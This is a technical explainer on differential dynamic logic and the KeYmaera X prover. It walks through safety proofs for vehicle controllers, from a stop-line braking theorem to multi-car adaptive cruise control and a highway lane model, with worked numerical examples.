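# Proving Vehicle Controllers Safe with Differential Dynamic Logic

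## What a safety proof about a vehicle says

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a formal language for systems in which a computer's decisions interact with continuous physical motion. Engineers use it to model a vehicle together with its controller and to prove that the model never leaves the states that count as safe. The logic's theorem prover, KeYmaera X, helps users build these proofs and accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X among the applications researchers have verified with it.

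The computer scientist André Platzer devised the logic. Platzer (2007), in *Differential Dynamic Logic for Verifying Parametric Hybrid Systems*, gave the first formal account and tried it on the speed control of a train. Platzer (2008) published the main theoretical results in a journal. The first prover, KeYmaera, came out in November 2007. Its developers built it on KeY, a prover for Java programs, and its name is a pun on the Chimera, the hybrid monster of Greek myth. KeYmaeraD followed in 2011 and KeYmaera X in April 2015, each written from scratch (Mitsch and Platzer, 2020, *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family*). KeYmaera X is still under development. Its developers moved it to the programming language Scala 3 in 2026, according to the theorem-proving results of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools (Mitsch, Jin and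 colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

### Decisions at moments, motion all the time

A vehicle under computer control changes in two ways. Its software reads the sensors, computes, and issues a command, such as to brake, which changes the commanded acceleration in a discrete step. The car's position and speed change continuously, and each command stays in effect until the next one replaces it. At 30 metres per second, a car whose software decides every half second travels 15 metres under each command, which may be out of date before the next one arrives. A system that combines discrete steps with continuous change is called a hybrid system, and *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* (Platzer, 2025) gives cars, aircraft, trains and robots as the most typical examples.

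Because a vehicle combines discrete control decisions with continuous motion, its safety is hard to judge from any single moment. A car still far from an obstacle may already be moving too fast to stop in time. Whether a command is safe now depends on all the states the car could reach afterwards, including those that result from later commands.

A test that ends in a collision is good evidence that a vehicle's design is unsafe, and engineers can use it to find the fault. A test that ends well is much weaker evidence that the design is safe. Platzer (2012), in *Logics of Dynamical Systems*, points out that most such systems have infinitely many possible states, so no finite set of tests alone can show safety in the situations that nobody tried. Even trying only ten values each for the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead, the gap, the grip of the road and the delay of the software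 takes 100,000 tests of one decision, and a trip involves thousands of decisions, each of which starts wherever the previous one left the car. A case between two tested cases will often behave like its neighbours, but showing that it does requires an argument about the system, and a proof is one way to supply it.

### Hybrid programs

A safety proof starts from an exact description of the vehicle. In dL, this description is a hybrid program, written in a programming language with only seven kinds of statement, one of which is the differential equation. A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes. For example, `x′ = v` means that the position x changes at speed v.

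| Statement | Notation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | `x := e` | x takes the value of e at once |
| Arbitrary choice of a value | `x := *` | x takes any real number whatever |
| Test | `?Q` | if Q is true, the run continues unchanged; if Q is false, the run does not count |
| Differential equation with a domain | `x′ = f(x) & Q` | x changes continuously at the rate f(x), for any length of time (possibly none), as long as Q stays true |
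| Sequence | `α; β` | α runs first, then β |
| Choice | `α ∪ β` | either α or β runs |
| Repetition | `α*` | α runs any number of times, possibly none |

Time passes only while a differential equation is running, so every other statement is instantaneous. If a model needs a clock, the modeller adds a variable t with `t′ = 1`.

Several of these statements deliberately leave open what will happen. Nobody knows exactly when the driver ahead will brake, and a model that fixed the moment would be wrong about most real drivers. As Platzer explains in the 2019 overview, even the designers of a car, who could in principle find out exactly when their controller speeds up, may do better to model it as something that either accelerates or brakes. The model becomes simpler and the proof covers more.

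The following program, a car on a straight road from Platzer's 2012 survey, uses most of the statements:

```
( (?χ; a := A  ∪  a := −b);  {x′ = v, v′ = a & v ≥ 0} )*
```

Here x is the position, v the speed and a the acceleration. In each round the controller either accelerates at A or brakes at b, and then the car moves. χ is a condition that the designer has yet to supply. When χ is false, the test removes every run that accelerates, so only braking remains. The domain `v ≥ 0` requires the motion to end when the speed reaches zero, so a braking car cannot roll backwards. A simple condition such as v ≤ 20 is not enough for most purposes, because even a slow car should not accelerate directly in front of a wall.

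A run that fails a test drops out of the behaviour that the model describes. The test does not report an error or correct the run. By writing a test, a modeller therefore decides which behaviours exist in the model.

### After every run, after some run

dL has two kinds of formula about hybrid programs. The box formula `[α] P` is true in a state if P holds after every run of the program α that starts there. The diamond formula `⟨α⟩ P` is true if P holds after at least one such run. Boxes express safety (the car never passes the stop line), and diamonds express liveness (the car can get to its destination). The rest of dL is ordinary logic over the real numbers, with "and", "or", "not", "implies", "for all" and "there is".

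A safety claim usually has the form `P → [α] Q`, which means that if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every run of α. If such a formula has a dL proof, it is valid, meaning true in every state, for every value of every variable.

The box formula is about the state after each run, but in most models it also covers collisions during a run. Differential equations can stop at any moment and repetitions after any round, so the moment of a collision is the final state of some shorter run. If a car drives through a pedestrian and stops ten metres further on, the formula therefore covers the collision as well as the car's final position.

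If α has no runs from some state, the box formula `[α] P` is true there because there are no runs to check. The diamond formula guards against this by requiring at least one run to exist. The nested formula `[α]⟨β⟩ P` means that after every run of α, some run of β reaches a state where P holds. For instance, it could express that after any manoeuvre by another driver, the car still has some way back to a safe position. However, a diamond formula guarantees only that a suitable run exists, and a particular controller may never take it.

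For vehicles the program inside the box nearly always has the same form, a loop in which control and motion alternate:

```
initial conditions  →  [(control; plant)*] safe
```

The plant is the physical part of the model, written as differential equations. The star allows any number of rounds, so a proof of this formula holds for a trip of any length.

### A very small car

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the method with an example they call "cartoonishly simplified". A car moves along a line, and its position p must stay positive. The controller sets the velocity v directly and instantly, which is impossible in a real car. It runs at least once every T seconds.

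```
control  =  v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)
plant    =  t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}

T > 0 ∧ p > 0  →  [(control; plant)*] p > 0
```

In the control part, v takes any value, and the test then keeps only the values for which the car would still be at a positive position after T seconds. In the plant, the clock t starts at zero and the car moves at velocity v for any duration up to T seconds, so the model does not assume that the software runs at regular intervals.

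For example, if p is 10 metres and T is half a second, any velocity above −20 metres per second passes the test. If the controller picks −19, the car is at 0.5 metres half a second later, and only velocities above −1 pass in the next round. The car can keep getting closer to zero without ever reaching it.

The formula holds because the position t seconds into a round is p + v·t. If v is zero or positive, the car does not get any closer to zero. If v is negative, the position is lowest at the end of the round, where it is at least p + T·v, which the test ensures is positive. So if the position is positive at the start of a round, it is still positive at the end. The condition `T > 0 ∧ p > 0` is therefore a loop invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and still true after each round. With this invariant, KeYmaera X can prove the formula for any number of rounds.

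The control part of this model describes all the velocities that are safe in each state, which makes it a control envelope rather than a single controller. Many controllers fit inside this envelope, including one that always chooses v = 0, one that drives away at top speed, and one that sets v to −p/(2T) and so at most halves its distance to zero in each round. One proof covers them all, so the designers can later replace one with another without proving the envelope safe again. They still have to show that the actual software stays inside it. For this reason, Prebet and colleagues recommend envelopes that are as wide as safety permits. A narrower envelope is also safe, but it rules out good driving along with bad. The narrowest one here allows only v = 0, so the car never moves.

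### Letters in place of numbers

T is a symbolic parameter, so the proof holds whether the controller reacts within ten milliseconds or needs two seconds. The test depends on T, and a longer T permits only gentler approaches to zero. The initial position is also symbolic, so a single proof covers infinitely many starting points.

Platzer explained in the 2007 paper why parameters are left as letters. Whether a system is safe often depends on a relation between its parameters, such as a train's braking force and the point at which it starts to brake, and engineers do not always know that relation in advance. A tool that works with concrete numbers may find a specific crash, but it is difficult to derive from one crash the general condition that would have prevented it. Letters do make the arithmetic harder. The condition 2x + b·y ≥ 0 is linear when b is a number, but when b is a letter it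 contains a product of two unknowns, which tools restricted to linear arithmetic cannot handle.

The modeller decides separately for each parameter whether to give it a number or leave it symbolic. The sample file with which Mitsch and colleagues explain the input format of KeYmaera X models a car that accelerates or brakes, much like the one above. It sets the maximum acceleration to 5 but requires only that the braking power b satisfy b > 0. A proof about this car therefore holds for every positive braking power, but only for a maximum acceleration of 5. The property to be proved is that the speed never becomes negative. The differential equation in the model already has `v ≥ 0` as its domain, so the result follows almost at once and does not show that the car avoids collisions. To understand such a proof, one has to read the whole formula: the conditions before the arrow, the program in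 the box and the property after it.

Prebet and colleagues keep the car length, speed limit, reaction time and braking powers symbolic in their full highway model. They require that b, the braking that the ego vehicle (the one whose controller they verify) can guarantee, is at most B, the hardest braking of any car. The reaction time and braking may vary within their bounds during the trip.

The real vehicle must meet those bounds, and no proof can enforce them. If the small car's software once takes 0.6 seconds when T is 0.5, the car that chose −19 metres per second ends up 1.4 metres past zero, and the theorem is still true. Platzer joked in 2019 that anyone can take a proved model of a bouncing ball, rename the file `car.kyx` and prove it again, without making any actual car safer.

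### The contrast with numerical reachability

Other tools, including CORA and JuliaReach, work numerically from the start. They take a set of starting states, compute a set that contains every state reachable from there, and check that this set misses the dangerous region. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, used both on a platoon of three vehicles that can lose radio contact, with fixed distance limits of 30, 42 and 50 metres and mostly for 20 seconds of driving. In one scenario CORA also covered all later time, by checking that the reachable set, slightly enlarged, is entered again; this took 162 seconds. The results are normally limited in time, however, and Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, report that for nonlinear systems these methods are usually very sensitive to the size of the starting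 set. KeYmaera X accepts unbounded starting sets and unbounded time. On a chemical reaction with three parameter settings, one symbolic proof covered all three in half a second, while the numerical tools needed between 69 and 6,287 seconds per setting. That example favours KeYmaera X, because the property to be proved (the concentrations always add up to the same total) follows directly from the rates of change, which sum to zero. JuliaReach solved another problem in the same competition, a pair of coupled oscillators, for which KeYmaera X could not be entered at all.

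## A worked proof: braking before a fixed point

The car in the previous section could change its speed instantly, but a real car keeps moving forward while it brakes. The simplest useful theorem about braking concerns a car on a straight road that must never pass a fixed point m, such as a stop line or a parked lorry. The car is at position x with speed v. Its controller either accelerates at rate A or brakes at rate b, and it makes a new decision at least once every T seconds.

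```
control  =  (?χ; a := A)  ∪  a := −b
plant    =  t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}

v² ≤ 2b(m − x) ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ T > 0
      →  [(control; plant)*] x ≤ m
```

Platzer (2012) gives essentially this theorem in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, with a traffic light at m. The program is the previous section's straight-road car with a clock added. Before starting the proof, we need to explain where the condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x) comes from and what the test χ should be.

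### The stopping distance

Suppose the car brakes at b from speed v. After s seconds its speed is v − b·s, so it comes to a standstill after v/b seconds. In s seconds it covers v·s − b·s²/2 metres. Putting v/b in place of s gives the stopping distance:

```
v·(v/b) − b·(v/b)²/2  =  v²/(2b)
```

At 30 m/s with brakes that deliver 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 56.25 metres. At half the speed it is a quarter of that, about 14 metres.

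The car can still stop in time exactly when its stopping distance fits into the gap that remains, so when v²/(2b) ≤ m − x. Multiplying by 2b removes the division and gives v² ≤ 2b(m − x). Platzer expresses the connection as a dL formula of its own:

```
v ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0  →  ( v² ≤ 2b(m − x)  ↔  [{x′ = v, v′ = −b}] x ≤ m )
```

The double arrow means that the box on the right, a claim about the whole future of a braking car, is equivalent to an inequality in the car's current position and speed. The theorem's starting condition is therefore as weak as possible. From any state that violates it, a car braking at b passes m, and a car that accelerates for some of the time passes m even sooner, so no controller with these brakes can keep the car safe.

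### When the car may accelerate

Accelerating now is safe if the car could keep it up for the full T seconds and still stop before m afterwards. In dL this takes one box inside another:

```
[t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = A, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}] [{x′ = v, v′ = −b}] x ≤ m
```

In the lecture slides *Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) first uses this whole formula as the test in the program, then works out the equivalent arithmetic condition. The formula is a clear statement of what the designer wants, but the car's computer needs a condition it can evaluate from the current values of x and v.

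Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, derive that arithmetic for a stop sign. In T seconds of acceleration the car covers A·T²/2 + T·v metres and reaches the speed v + A·T. From that speed it needs (v + A·T)²/(2b) metres to stop, which multiplies out to v²/(2b) + (A/b)(A·T²/2 + T·v). The gap has to hold both distances:

```
m − x  ≥  v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(A·T²/2 + T·v)
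```

This is χ. Its first term is the stopping distance from the current speed, and the rest is the extra distance needed because the controller may react late. The 1 in the bracket accounts for the distance the car covers before the next decision, and A/b accounts for the extra braking distance due to the speed gained in that time. With v = 30 m/s, A = 2 m/s², b = 8 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, these two parts are about 15.3 and 3.8 metres.

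Quesel and colleagues point out that no fixed safety margin can replace the reaction term in the theorem, because the proof covers arbitrarily large values. A margin of 20 metres would be just enough in this example, but at 50 m/s the term is almost 32 metres.

For the proof, it helps to multiply χ by 2b:

```
2b(m − x)  ≥  v² + (A + b)·(A·T² + 2T·v)
```

### The loop rule

The loop rule reduces trips of any length to a single round of control and motion. The user chooses a condition J, the loop invariant, and then has to prove three things:

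1. J is true at the start.
2. If J is true before a round, it is true after every run of that round: `J → [control; plant] J`.
3. J implies safety: `J → x ≤ m`.

The first two imply that J holds after any number of rounds, including zero. Together with the third, this implies the property that the engineers wanted.

The obvious candidate for J is x ≤ m itself, and it fails at the second obligation. A car one metre before the line at 30 m/s satisfies x ≤ m, and a moment later it is across the line even with its brakes fully on. The invariant has to contain information about the speed as well. The stopping condition does:

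```
J  =  v² ≤ 2b(m − x)
```

The assumptions about A, b and T stay available throughout the proof because the program never changes them. The condition v ≥ 0 does too, because it holds at the start and the speed never falls below zero in the plant.

Only the second of the three obligations involves the physics. The other two take one line each. J is true at the start because the theorem assumes it. J implies safety because v² is never negative and b is positive, so m − x cannot be negative either.

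### Taking one round apart

KeYmaera X breaks the round into pieces with one rule for each kind of statement. Each rule replaces a formula with another that is true in the same states and contains less program:

| Formula | Replacement |
|---|---|
| `[α; β] P` | `[α][β] P` |
| `[α ∪ β] P` | `[α] P ∧ [β] P` |
| `[?Q] P` | `Q → P` |
| `[x := e] P(x)` | `P(e)` |
| `[x′ = f(x) & Q] P(x)` | for every duration s ≥ 0: if Q holds along the solution up to time s, then P holds for the value that the solution has at s |

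The rule for choice has an "and" on its right-hand side. The proof must therefore succeed for accelerating and for braking, whichever the controller happens to pick. After the rules for sequence, choice, test and assignment, two goals are left:

```
braking:        J      →  [t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = −b, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}] J
accelerating:   J ∧ χ  →  [t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ =  A, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}] J
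```

The test χ is now an assumption in the second goal. The proof may use it because runs that fail the test do not exist in the model.

The last rule in the table removes the differential equations. While the acceleration is a constant a, the car's position after s seconds is x + v·s + a·s²/2 and its speed is v + a·s. Substituting these expressions for x and v in J leaves a formula that must be proved for every s between 0 and T at which the car has not yet stopped. This works because the solutions are polynomials. Driving round a bend leads to sines and cosines, which dL handles with differential invariants instead.

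### The remaining arithmetic

For braking, J after s seconds reads:

```
(v − b·s)²  ≤  2b·(m − x − v·s + b·s²/2)
```

When both sides are multiplied out, each contains −2b·v·s + b²·s². These terms cancel and leave v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which is J before the round, so the goal holds. Physically, the car's speed and the gap shrink together as it brakes, so that 2b(m − x) − v² stays constant, and a car that could only just stop in time at the beginning can still only just stop in time halfway through.

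For accelerating, J after s seconds reads:

```
(v + A·s)²  ≤  2b·(m − x − v·s − A·s²/2)
```

Sorting the terms turns this into:

```
2b(m − x)  ≥  v² + (A + b)·(A·s² + 2s·v)
```

This is χ with s in place of T. Because A, b and v are nonnegative, the right-hand side never decreases as s grows. The inequality holds for T, so it also holds for every s from 0 to T.

A reader can check both steps by hand. KeYmaera X passes such formulas to quantifier elimination, an algorithm that decides statements about real-number arithmetic. This completes the proof, which assumes no specific values for A, b, T, m or the initial speed.

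The safety theorem does not guarantee that the car makes progress. If someone typed x − m instead of m − x in the test, the car could never accelerate before the line, and the theorem would still be true. Platzer adds a liveness formula, `∀p ∃m ⟨(control; plant)*⟩ x ≥ p`, meaning that for every point p, some position of the light allows the car to reach p. This formula would also hold despite the typing error, since the light can be placed far behind the car, where the faulty test passes. The correct test also prevents some small movements near the line. At a standstill, χ requires a gap of (A/b + 1)·A·T²/2, which is 31 centimetres for the values above, so a car that has stopped 20 centimetres before the line stays there.

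### Leaving out the reaction term

Suppose a designer forgets the delay and lets the car accelerate whenever it could stop by braking immediately. The controller's test is then J itself. At 30 m/s and 57 metres from the line, the same car has a stopping distance of 56.25 metres, so the test passes and the controller accelerates. Half a second later the car is doing 31 m/s with 41.75 metres left, but it needs about 60 metres to stop. Even at full braking, it crosses the line at about 17 m/s (62 km/h).

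In the proof of this faulty design, the braking goal closes as before, but the accelerating goal does not. There the prover must show that 2b(m − x) is at least v² plus the reaction term, and it can assume only that 2b(m − x) is at least v², because the designer forgot that term.

Quesel and colleagues use failed proofs in this way on purpose. They gave the older prover KeYmaera a model of a car with no restriction on accelerating. The prover left open a goal that amounts to the stopping condition, which gave them part of the design. It also produced a counterexample in which a car 23 metres before the sign, moving at a speed of 986, accelerates for a tenth of a second and ends up 75.79 metres past the sign. If the speed is in metres per second, it is almost three times the speed of sound. The model allowed such unrealistic speeds, so a theorem covering all values had to hold for them too.

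The short test is nearly right in an event-triggered model, which interrupts the motion when the stopping distance equals the gap so that the controller can act. Quesel and colleagues prove such a version first, with a strict inequality in the test so that a car standing at the sign cannot set off again. But a car could match that model only with sensors that measure continuously and a controller that responds without delay. The time-triggered model, with its clock and bound T, requires only that the controller act again within time T. Platzer (2018) notes in *Reactions & Delays* that reaction delays complicate the control logic and the safety argument. Here, the complication is the second half of χ.

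### A less cautious test

χ assumes the worst, full acceleration for the full T seconds, even if the car only wants to hold its speed. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, studied what happens when the designer relaxes this. Selvaraj worked at Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software. In their design, the main driving software requests an acceleration, and a simple safety controller either passes the request on or brakes as hard as it can. With the worst-case test, they proved this design safe in KeYmaera X using the same invariant as above. In their model the critical point may even change from one decision to the next, provided that each new point leaves the car its stopping distance. A light that turns red too close to the car is outside the theorem, as it has to be.

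They then put the requested acceleration into the test in place of A. For the car above, a request to hold 30 m/s now needs a gap of 71.25 metres instead of 75.3. But the new formula is wrong when the request is to brake gently and the car stops before the T seconds are over. Take v = 2 m/s, T = 1 s, b = 8 m/s² and a request to brake at 4 m/s². The formula requires a gap of 0.25 metres, but the car travels 0.5 metres before it stops. With a gap of 0.3 metres, the test passes and the car overshoots by 0.2 metres. This happens because the formula applies the braking for the whole cycle, as if the car reversed after stopping and ended up where it began. Selvaraj and colleagues corrected it by adding a separate case for requests that stop the car within the cycle.

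The error showed up in the proof only because the plant may stop at any time up to T. Selvaraj and colleagues show that if the modeller adds a test that keeps only cycles of exactly T seconds, the faulty formula becomes provable. This is because the overshoot happens mid-cycle, and the changed model no longer covers those states.

After the correction, they also proved that the relaxed test never triggers braking earlier than the worst-case test, whatever the parameter values. A few simulations favoring the relaxed controller would not establish this.

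### One proof for dry roads and snow

The theorem covers different roads because the braking deceleration b is a parameter. The table varies only b, keeping v = 30 m/s, A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s. Very roughly, 8 m/s² is hard braking on dry asphalt and 2 m/s² is braking on packed snow.

| Braking b | Stopping distance | Reaction term | Gap needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 56 m | 19 m | 75 m |
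| 4 m/s² | 113 m | 23 m | 135 m |
| 2 m/s² | 225 m | 31 m | 256 m |

The proof covers these three rows and every value between them. The reaction term also grows, even though the reaction time is the same in each row, because weaker brakes take longer to remove the speed gained while the controller was waiting.

All of this depends on the car being able to brake at the rate b that the controller assumes. Suppose the controller uses 8 but a wet road allows only 4. At a gap of 76 metres the test passes, so the car accelerates for half a second, then brakes and crosses the line at almost 22 m/s, or 78 km/h. Assuming too low a value is safe but makes the controller too cautious. If it always assumes snow, a car travelling at 30 m/s will not accelerate unless it has 256 metres of free road. If a stop line comes into view at 200 metres at that speed, the theorem's starting condition is already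 false, even though the car could easily stop on the dry road.

The proof does not require the exact braking power to be known, however. Quesel and colleagues prove a version in which braking can vary between b and some stronger value, and can change after each decision. The test uses only b, the weakest braking. In another version, a disturbance factor d scales both braking and acceleration, and the stopping distance becomes v²/(2b·d). With d = 0.5, brakes rated at 8 slow the car at a rate of only 4.

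A guaranteed minimum for the whole road may still be far too pessimistic if only one stretch is bad. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) contains a dL proof for a vehicle whose braking depends on an unknown function of its position. The controller uses an upper limit F on this function and a limit k on how much it can rise per metre. It also keeps an estimate y, which is never below the true value at the current position, and lowers y whenever a tighter bound becomes available. Before the vehicle stops, the function can rise at most to y plus k times the longest possible braking distance, or to F if that is smaller. The invariant requires that the vehicle could stop in time even at this value, so a good estimate of the road just ahead lets it drive closer to the fixed point. F and k are still assumptions, as b was.

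## Keeping distance to other cars in a lane

Unlike a stop line, a car ahead moves and may brake at any moment, so a controller that follows it needs a test that includes its speed. Adaptive cruise control, which many cars have, holds a set speed and slows down for the car ahead. In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) designed such a controller and proved it safe in four steps, from two cars to a highway with many lanes.

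### Two cars

The car behind is at position x with speed v, and the car in front is at position y with speed w. In each round the driver in front picks any acceleration u between −B and A. The car behind may always brake, at any rate between b and B, and if it is standing still it may stay where it is. It may choose freely between −B and A only if it passes this test:

```
x + v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(A·T²/2 + T·v)  <  y + w²/(2B)
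```

As in the stop-line test, the left-hand side is the point where the car behind would stop if it accelerated at A for T seconds and then braked at b. The right-hand side is the point where the car in front would stop if it started braking at B now. The new term w²/(2B) lets the car behind follow more closely, because the car in front cannot stop instantly.

The loop invariant compares the two stopping points without the reaction term:

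```
J  =  x < y  ∧  x + v²/(2b) < y + w²/(2B)
```

The driver in front cannot make J false. The stopping point on the right changes at the rate w·(1 + u/B), which is never negative because u is never below −B. The stopping point on the left changes at the rate v·(1 + a/b), which is zero or negative whenever the car behind brakes at b or harder, so such braking keeps J true. During this braking, J is a simple example of a differential invariant, a condition that we can prove stays true along a differential equation by looking at its rates of change, without solving the equation.

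Loos and colleagues used a longer proof in KeYmaera. They divided the two drivers' possible choices into 15 cases and started with the most dangerous one, in which the car in front brakes at B while the car behind accelerates at A. Then they showed that weaker braking in front or weaker acceleration behind only makes the situation safer.

Comparing stopping points is enough only because B is at least as large as b. Suppose the car behind is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while a car 5 metres ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². Their stopping points are about 56 and 105 metres from the rear car's initial position, so J is true by a wide margin. But the rear car hits the one ahead after about 0.6 seconds, even if both brake fully. Loos and colleagues exclude such cases by defining B as a limit for all cars, including the one behind.

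The theorem for two cars also assumes a straight lane, accurate readings of the other car's position and speed at least every T seconds, and acceleration that takes effect as soon as the software sets it. It assumes the cars are points, though adding a car length to x removes this assumption.

### Any number of cars

Loos and colleagues modeled a whole lane in quantified dL, an extension of dL in which one statement can act on every car at once. Each car i has its own position x(i), speed v(i) and acceleration a(i). The formulas don't fix the number of cars, so the proof covers any number of them. A proof with separate variables for each of five cars would cover only those five.

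This step needs more assumptions. At every update, each car must be able to tell which car is directly ahead of it. All cars run the same kind of controller and receive updates at the same moments, and none overtakes. A stationary car marks the end of the lane.

A driver can do everything right towards the car directly ahead and still worry about the car beyond it. In some models of dense traffic the reaction delays add up along the line until somebody crashes. Here they do not, because the safe distance carries over from one pair of cars to the next. If car 1 is safely behind car 2, and car 2 is safely behind car 3, then:

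```
x₁ + v₁²/(2b)  <  x₂ + v₂²/(2B)  ≤  x₂ + v₂²/(2b)  <  x₃ + v₃²/(2B)
```

The middle step holds because B ≥ b. So car 1 is also safely behind car 3 and, by repeating the argument, behind every car further ahead.

This splits the proof into two independent parts. The first shows that an arbitrary car stays safely behind its leader. A car's controller reads only that car's state and the position and speed of the car ahead, and sets only that car's acceleration, so this part can ignore the other cars and follows from the two-car theorem. The second part is the chain of inequalities above, which involves no motion. Neither part grows with the number of cars. If engineers change the controller, they have to redo only the two-car proof.

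### Cars that join and leave

In the next model, cars can appear in and disappear from the lane. A car may disappear at any time because the chain of inequalities implies that the car behind it is already safely behind the car that was in front of it. A new car may appear with any position and speed, as long as J holds between it and each of its neighbours.

With b = 6, B = 8 and all cars at 30 m/s, J requires 18.75 metres on each side of the new car, not counting the length of the cars. The model makes this small gap safe by running all controllers immediately after a car appears, before any time passes, so the car behind begins to brake at once. If it started braking half a second late, it would travel 15 metres first, and would crash if the new car braked at 8 m/s². A merging rule for real traffic would also need a term for reaction time.

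Loos and colleagues then put many such lanes side by side. A car changing lanes is in both lanes from the start of the manoeuvre until it has moved over completely. In the verified model, no car has to make room for another, and a merging car waits until the gap is large enough. If merging cars could ask others to make room, two cars merging at the same time, one ahead of a third car and one behind it, could ask the third car to slow down and speed up at once.

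The proof treats the controllers of different lanes as independent, so the theorem for one lane applies to every lane. But a car straddling two lanes needs an acceleration that is safe with respect to the car ahead in each. The proof does not state this requirement explicitly, so an engineer who uses the result should add it. The paper does not cover curved lanes, inaccurate sensors or updates that reach different cars at different times, which it leaves for future work.

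KeYmaera checked the two-car proof. Loos and colleagues wrote the proofs for the larger systems by hand, using the rules of quantified dL. The developers of KeYmaeraD used it to prove that a car control system with a varying number of cars is collision-free.

### A finer test for driving behind

In 2025 the formal-methods conference ABZ asked participants to control an autonomous car on a highway. The highway model by Prebet and colleagues, one of the responses, covers a single lane with the ego vehicle and one other car, which may be ahead or behind. Both cars have length L, and neither exceeds a speed limit V.

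```
other  =  u := *;  ?(−B ≤ u ≤ A)

ego    =  a := *;  ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A);
          if a passes neither the test for driving behind nor the test for driving ahead:
              if behind:   a := *;  ?(−B ≤ a ≤ −b)
              if ahead:    a := *;  ?(G ≤ a ≤ A)
```

The other car may do anything that its engine and brakes allow. The ego vehicle also chooses freely, and a fallback replaces its choice only if that choice fails the test. When the ego vehicle is behind, it falls back to braking at some rate between b and B. When it is ahead, it falls back to accelerating at some rate between G and A, where G is the acceleration it can guarantee. The model fixes neither the exact rate nor the time between decisions, so both may vary within their bounds during the trip.

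The test for driving behind requires the cars to be at least L apart now. The rest depends on the chosen acceleration a:

| Choice | Required |
|---|---|
| The car brakes at b or harder | `x + v²/(2b) + L < y + w²/(2B)` |
| The car brakes more gently than b and comes to a stop within T seconds | `x + v²/(−2a) + L < y + w²/(2B)` |
| Anything else | `x + v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)·(a·T²/2 + T·v) + L < y + w²/(2B)` |

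Braking harder than b does not reduce the required distance, because a moment later the road may allow only b. A car that stops gently within the cycle needs only its actual stopping distance. Selvaraj and colleagues added the same case to their stop-line test. For all other choices, the requirement is the 2011 test with the chosen acceleration a in place of the greatest possible one and the car length added.

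Between two decisions, the proof uses the same conditions but replaces T with the time left until the next decision. The left-hand side of the last row is then the point where the ego vehicle will stop if it accelerates at a until that decision and then brakes at b. This point stays fixed while the vehicle accelerates at a, and the other car's stopping point does not come closer, as we saw above. So the inequality still holds even if the other driver brakes, accelerates and brakes again within one cycle of the ego vehicle.

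### The distances in numbers

Suppose both cars do 30 m/s, the ego vehicle can guarantee b = 6 m/s², the other car brakes at B = 8 m/s² at most, and both are 5 metres long. The ego vehicle wants to accelerate at 2 m/s² and decides every half second. After half a second it will still be moving, so the last row of the table applies. Its stopping distance is 900/12 = 75 metres. The reaction term is (2/6 + 1)·(0.25 + 15), or about 20.3 metres. The other car needs 900/16 = 56.25 metres to stop. The positions must therefore differ by more than

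```
75 + 20.3 + 5 − 56.25  ≈  44 metres
```

This leaves 39 metres between the bumpers, or 1.3 seconds of driving. The next table changes one value at a time.

| b | T | Ego vehicle's stopping distance | Reaction term | Difference in position | Time gap between bumpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 75 m | 20.3 m | 44 m | 1.3 s |
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 112.5 m | 22.9 m | 84 m | 2.6 s |
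| 6 m/s² | 1 s | 75 m | 41.3 m | 65 m | 2.0 s |

The distance nearly doubles in the row where the ego vehicle can count on braking at only 4 m/s² while the other car may still brake at 8 m/s². On a wet road, both cars brake less well. If the engineers could also guarantee that the other car never brakes harder than 5 m/s², the distance would drop from 84 to about 50 metres. They would need good evidence for that, since a single car with better tyres would violate the assumption.

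The required difference also depends on the choice of a. In the first row, holding 30 m/s requires a difference of 38.75 metres, while braking at 6 m/s² or harder requires 23.75 metres. Below 23.75 metres, no controller can guarantee safety, because the other car may brake at 8 m/s² while the ego vehicle achieves only 6 m/s².

When the cars exchange their data by radio, engineers can partly choose T. Waiting longer for an update makes it more likely to arrive in time but lowers the greatest safe acceleration. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) combines the verified controller with a model of wireless communication to study this trade-off. In our example with b = 6 and a difference of 50 metres, a car with T = 0.5 may accelerate at about 4.1 m/s², but with T = 1 it has to brake at about 0.7 m/s².

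All these distances depend on the car ahead needing 56 metres to stop. If it hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, an ego vehicle following at 44 metres that had just begun to accelerate hits it at about 26 m/s. The theorem does not cover this crash, because the car ahead decelerates at a rate much greater than B.

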